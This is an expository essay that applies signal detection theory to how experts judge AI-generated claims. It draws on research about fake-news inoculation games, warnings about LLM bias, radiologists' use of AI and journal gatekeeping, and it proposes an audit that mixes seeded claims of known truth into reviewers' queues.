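### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory measures both kinds of mistake together. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip will catch every plane and also raise many false alarms. He can cut the false alarms by reporting fewer blips, but then he misses planes.

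Suppose the chemist gives every claim a score for how convincing she finds it. The scores of true claims and the scores of false claims form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Her discrimination is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. She accepts the claims that score above her threshold. She can move the threshold, but doing so doesn't change her discrimination.

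In this example, 65 of 1,000 claims are true, the 6.5% rate from DeepMind's sweep of Erdős problems. The table's lax threshold is 0.5 standard deviations above the average false claim, and its strict threshold is 1.5.

| Discrimination | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 65) | False claims accepted (of 935) | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lax | 45 | 289 | 13% |
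| 1 | Strict | 20 | 62 | 24% |
| 2 | Strict | 45 | 62 | 42% |

When she moves from the lax threshold to the strict one, she accepts 227 fewer false claims and 25 fewer true ones. If she also raises her discrimination from 1 to 2, she recovers those 25 true claims without accepting any more false ones.

With the earlier payoffs ($100,000 gained from a true claim, $50,000 lost on a false one), she loses about $10 million with the lax threshold and $1.1 million with the strict one. With the better discrimination, she gains $1.4 million. If her discrimination stays at 1, the best threshold would accept about five true claims and six false ones and gain her roughly $140,000, which is hardly better than rejecting everything. A very strict threshold is therefore a reasonable response to poor discrimination when mistakes are expensive, but it rejects nearly all the true claims.

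The share of decisions she gets right would not show this. It is 69% with the lax threshold, 89% with the strict one, and 93.5% if she rejects every claim without reading it, so a manager who tracks this share will reward a reviewer who never accepts anything.

Anyone who knows both acceptance rates can work out the discrimination:

discrimination = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

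Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(69%) is 0.5, z(31%) is −0.5 and z(7%) is about −1.5. Discrimination is 1 in the first two rows of the table and 2 in the third. Researchers who collect ratings on a scale often use a related measure, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. That chance is 50% for someone who is guessing, 76% if discrimination is 1, and 92% if it is 2.

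### Games that teach people to spot fake news

Psychologists have argued for several years about whether training in skepticism changes people's threshold or their discrimination. Most of the debate is about Bad News, a free online game in which players spread misinformation to win followers. Players learn six techniques, such as impersonating someone or promoting a conspiracy theory. The designers compare the game to a vaccine because it exposes people to a weakened form of the misinformation they will meet later.

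Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing Bad News. But that would happen whether they had become more discerning or just more suspicious. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players didn't get better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they became more inclined to call everything false.

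One of the reanalysed experiments used 18 false headlines and only three true ones, and the original researchers left the true ones out of their main analysis. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, players were no better at telling true headlines from false ones at any of four later tests, the last after 13 weeks, but they were more suspicious at all four. In another experiment, the game made players more suspicious of a relatively ambiguous set of headlines and had little effect on a clearer set. This is a problem for the chemist, who needs help with ambiguous claims.

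In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students repeated one of the original experiments with more true items. Among 180 players, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. The players' ability to tell the two apart didn't change.

The game's supporters replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. Stafford found this fairly persuasive, but noted that all 33 experiments came from the supporters' research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are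 unrealistically easy to spot, combining them doesn't remove it.

Two other results are evidence against the game. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, followed up an Indian study that had found a clear improvement. Everyone in the Indian study saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so they may have improved only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 participants. The chance of rating a true headline above a false one was 73% before the game and 72% after, though their sample was too small to detect a very small improvement. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, combines data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Overall, inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter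 but no better at telling true from false.

Two analyses of about the same size therefore reached opposite conclusions, and the question is still open. The critics seem to have the better case on the games, because the independent replication by Graham and colleagues supports them and the improvements found tend to be small. Both sides now accept that studies have to measure belief in true items as well as false ones.

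Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game may fail because the techniques it teaches aren't unique to fake news. Reputable newspapers also publish polarizing coverage, for example. A course that taught the chemist to distrust fluent prose, precise figures and confident explanations would have the same fault, because the system writes its true and false claims in the same style.

She may also be too strict already. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) reviewed 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Fact-checked headlines are very different from chemistry, and an expert who expects nine claims in ten to be wrong should reject most of them. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that people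 are naturally too gullible and that more suspicion always helps.

There is less research on advice from language models, but the pattern looks similar. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate numbers from images. Participants answered, read a model's advice and answered again. Adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain parts of the advice or leaving the answer implicit reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally didn't help people both follow good advice and ignore bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

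In the preprint's one encouraging result, paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination without changing the threshold. Attention and effort may therefore matter more than lessons in what to distrust. Seabrooke and colleagues favour practice with feedback on many examples, since people often judge headlines fairly well without being able to say how. The evidence for this approach is mixed, and in the preprint feedback had no significant effect on discrimination or the threshold.

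### A warning that weakened true corrections

If warnings make people resist an AI's arguments, it matters whether the arguments were right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who each held at least one common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each person discussed the misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the view most academic economists hold and not to invent evidence.

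Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no warning. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. The third group read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing political party. The fourth read the same warning along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

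| Warning | Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Biased towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about the chief executive | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% and cut the share of people who gave up the misconception entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect. People who had read the strongest warning wrote and argued more. People who said they knew a lot about the topic reacted to the warnings in much the same way as everyone else.

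So the warnings did weaken accurate corrections, and they couldn't have weakened anything else, because the model never argued for a falsehood. (This takes the economists' consensus as the truth, and DiGiuseppe and Robison let the model decide what the consensus was.) Without false arguments, the experiment can't show how the warnings affected discrimination between true and false ones. The warnings might have reduced belief in false arguments more, less or equally. But they didn't depend on whether the model was right, so they gave people no help in telling when to believe it.

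Other researchers present this kind of resistance as protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present only one side of an issue. One version also told people which answer the AI had been instructed to argue for. That is more useful than a hint of bias, because a reader who knows which side the AI is arguing can allow for the evidence it leaves out. Even so, the warning would protect people only to the extent that the arguments were misleading. If the chemist's department puts a banner over every AI proposal saying that the system was trained to please its readers, the banner may well be true, but it will appear over the good proposals as well as the bad ones.

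### What experts lose by discounting advice

Wrong advice from AI can mislead experts, but they also lose a good deal by ignoring correct advice. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people tended to rely more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. National security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their work, relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered. The advice they discounted came from a simple source of estimates that made no long arguments and had not been trained to win approval.

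The most detailed evidence comes from radiologists. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and overlooked how far it depended on the same information as their own judgment. The second error can leave an expert too impressed by an AI that agrees with her, even if she is too skeptical of one that contradicts her. If a radiologist and an AI both respond to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

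*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. The more accurate a radiologist was without AI, the less it helped. A radiologist one standard deviation above average gained about 0.7 percentage points less than an otherwise similar average colleague, enough to cancel the benefit. The average scores alone don't show whether better radiologists ignored good advice or the AI gave them little new information.

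The same difficulty affects a much larger study of radiologists at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans, from a hospital system that was introducing an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

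The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, or that they had stopped looking as carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring but too crude a measure to settle the question. That would require checking which of the rejected clots were real. Goldsmith-Pinkham had later scans for some disagreements in the other direction, where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, radiologist and AI both found no clot, but treatment can dissolve a clot in the meantime.

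### What experts lose by rejecting novel work

Scientists were rejecting unusual ideas long before AI systems began proposing them. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016) describes a real grant competition at a research university in which the researchers randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

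The random assignment makes this good evidence that reviewers mark novelty down. It doesn't show that they were wrong to do so, because nobody found out which proposals would have succeeded. Novel projects may fail more often, in which case reviewers who score them lower are using the base rate correctly.

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. On the whole, though, the journals judged well, and papers that editors and reviewers liked better tended to receive more citations.

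The 14 rejected papers don't necessarily show that the editors judged badly. Leading journals reject most submissions, so even good editors will reject some future successes, and citations measure influence rather than truth. But the study found a loss that the journals' own records would never have revealed, because the rejected authors sent their papers elsewhere. A rejected AI proposal usually stays in somebody's chat history, so an organization that wants to know what it is losing has to search for those proposals.

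### An audit

Suppose the chemist's company receives 1,000 unconventional AI claims a year, and a group of reviewers accepts or rejects each one. The company can run an audit in four steps.

1. Collect claims whose truth is already known from experiments but not from the literature. The true ones could be surprising results from the company's own labs, and the false ones could be promising ideas that failed.
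2. Have the usual AI system write a case for each, with the same instructions every time and without telling it which are true. Slip these seeds into the queue over the year.
3. Record which seeds the reviewers accept, and compute the false rejection rate among the true seeds and the false acceptance rate among the false ones.
4. Draw a random sample of the real claims that reviewers rejected, and test them.

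Somebody outside the group has to keep the list of seeds and step in before anyone spends money on a false one. The reviewers also mustn't recognise the seeds. In one of the Bad News studies, the true headlines had been so widely reported that people rated them near the top of the scale before they played, which left no room to measure an improvement. A true seed that a reviewer has heard about at a conference has the same problem. Adding the seeds slowly also helps, because reviewers may lower their threshold if half the queue is suddenly good.

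Using too few seeds makes the estimate imprecise. If the company uses 20 true and 20 false seeds and measures a discrimination of 1, the real figure could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8. With 100 of each, the range is about 0.6 to 1.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 1 to 2 after a training course, the company would need about 70 of each kind before the course and another 70 of each after. Half of the reviewers should see the two sets in the opposite order, as Seabrooke and colleagues arranged with their headlines.

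Suppose the reviewers accept 31 of 100 true seeds and 7 of 100 false ones. Over the year they also accept 82 real claims, and trials show that 20 of those work. If they accept true claims at the same rate as true seeds, about 65 true claims (20/0.31) arrived that year, and the reviewers rejected about 45 of them. Allowing only for chance variation in how many seeds they accept, the number rejected is probably between 30 and 70. With 20 true seeds instead of 100, the range would be roughly 20 to 120.

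That estimate depends on the seeds being about as hard to judge as the real claims, and the way to check this is with the sample of rejections. But only 45 of the 918 rejections (about 5%) are true claims, so a small sample provides very little evidence.

| Rejections tested | True claims expected | Chance of finding none | Highest plausible share of true claims if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|
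| 20 | 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 15 | Almost zero | 1% |

Finding no discoveries in a test of 20 rejections is weak evidence that a company discards few of them. A company that discards 45 discoveries a year would get that result more than a third of the time. Even 60 failures in a row would only just rule out a loss of that size. If the 918 rejections included only five discoveries, the company would have to test more than 400 to be 95% sure of finding one, which would cost over $4 million at $10,000 a test.

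So the company should rely mostly on the seeds, since it is already known whether they are true. Checking a sample of about 60 rejections is enough to catch a serious mismatch with the seed results. Based on the seeds, about three of the rejected claims in the sample should be true. If the company finds ten, its seeds were too easy.

A sample of the same size gives a more precise estimate if reviewers record a score for each claim as well as a verdict. In the example, 252 of the rejected claims would have passed the lax threshold, and 25 of them are true. Only 20 of the other 666 are true. The company can test 30 claims from each group, then multiply the number of true claims it finds by 8.4 for the first group and by 22.2 for the second. It has to pick the claims at random within each group.

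Testing also produces false discoveries. If contamination makes 5% of failing reactions look successful, a sample of 60 rejections will contain about three false successes, as many as the true ones. The company should repeat every reaction that appears to succeed before it blames a reviewer. It has to run the reactions rather than ask a second reviewer, because rereading the same argument isn't an independent check.

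The seeds show different problems in different ways. In the table, each row assumes 100 seeds of each kind.

| True seeds accepted | False seeds accepted | Discrimination | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 50 | 1 | The threshold is too lax, unless trials are very cheap |
| 31 | 7 | 1 | The threshold may be too strict, depending on what mistakes cost |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | Reviewers can't tell true from false, so no threshold will help |
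| 30 | 50 | −0.5 | False claims are more convincing than true ones |

A training course that moves the reviewers from the first row to the second doesn't change their discrimination. False acceptances will drop sharply, so everyone will probably call the course a success, but the reviewers will now reject 69 of the 100 true seeds instead of 16. If the reviewers' results match the third row, the company should stop asking them to judge arguments of this kind and spend the money on independent checks.

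The last row represents the stronger claim, that an expert's being convinced by an output can be a reason to doubt it. An audit is a good way to test whether this holds for a particular system and group of experts. Before acting on the result, the company should look at each AI system's claims separately, since combining claims from different systems can produce the same pattern.

One chemist won't see enough claims in a year to do any of this alone. Several labs could share a pool of seeds, which would also make the seeds harder to recognise. They could pay reviewers a small bonus for each true seed they accept and each false one they reject. If half the seeds were true, a reviewer who rejected everything would earn only half the possible bonus. The chemist can at least write down each claim she rejects, with her estimate and the test that would settle it, and search the literature once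 a year to see whether anybody has run that test.
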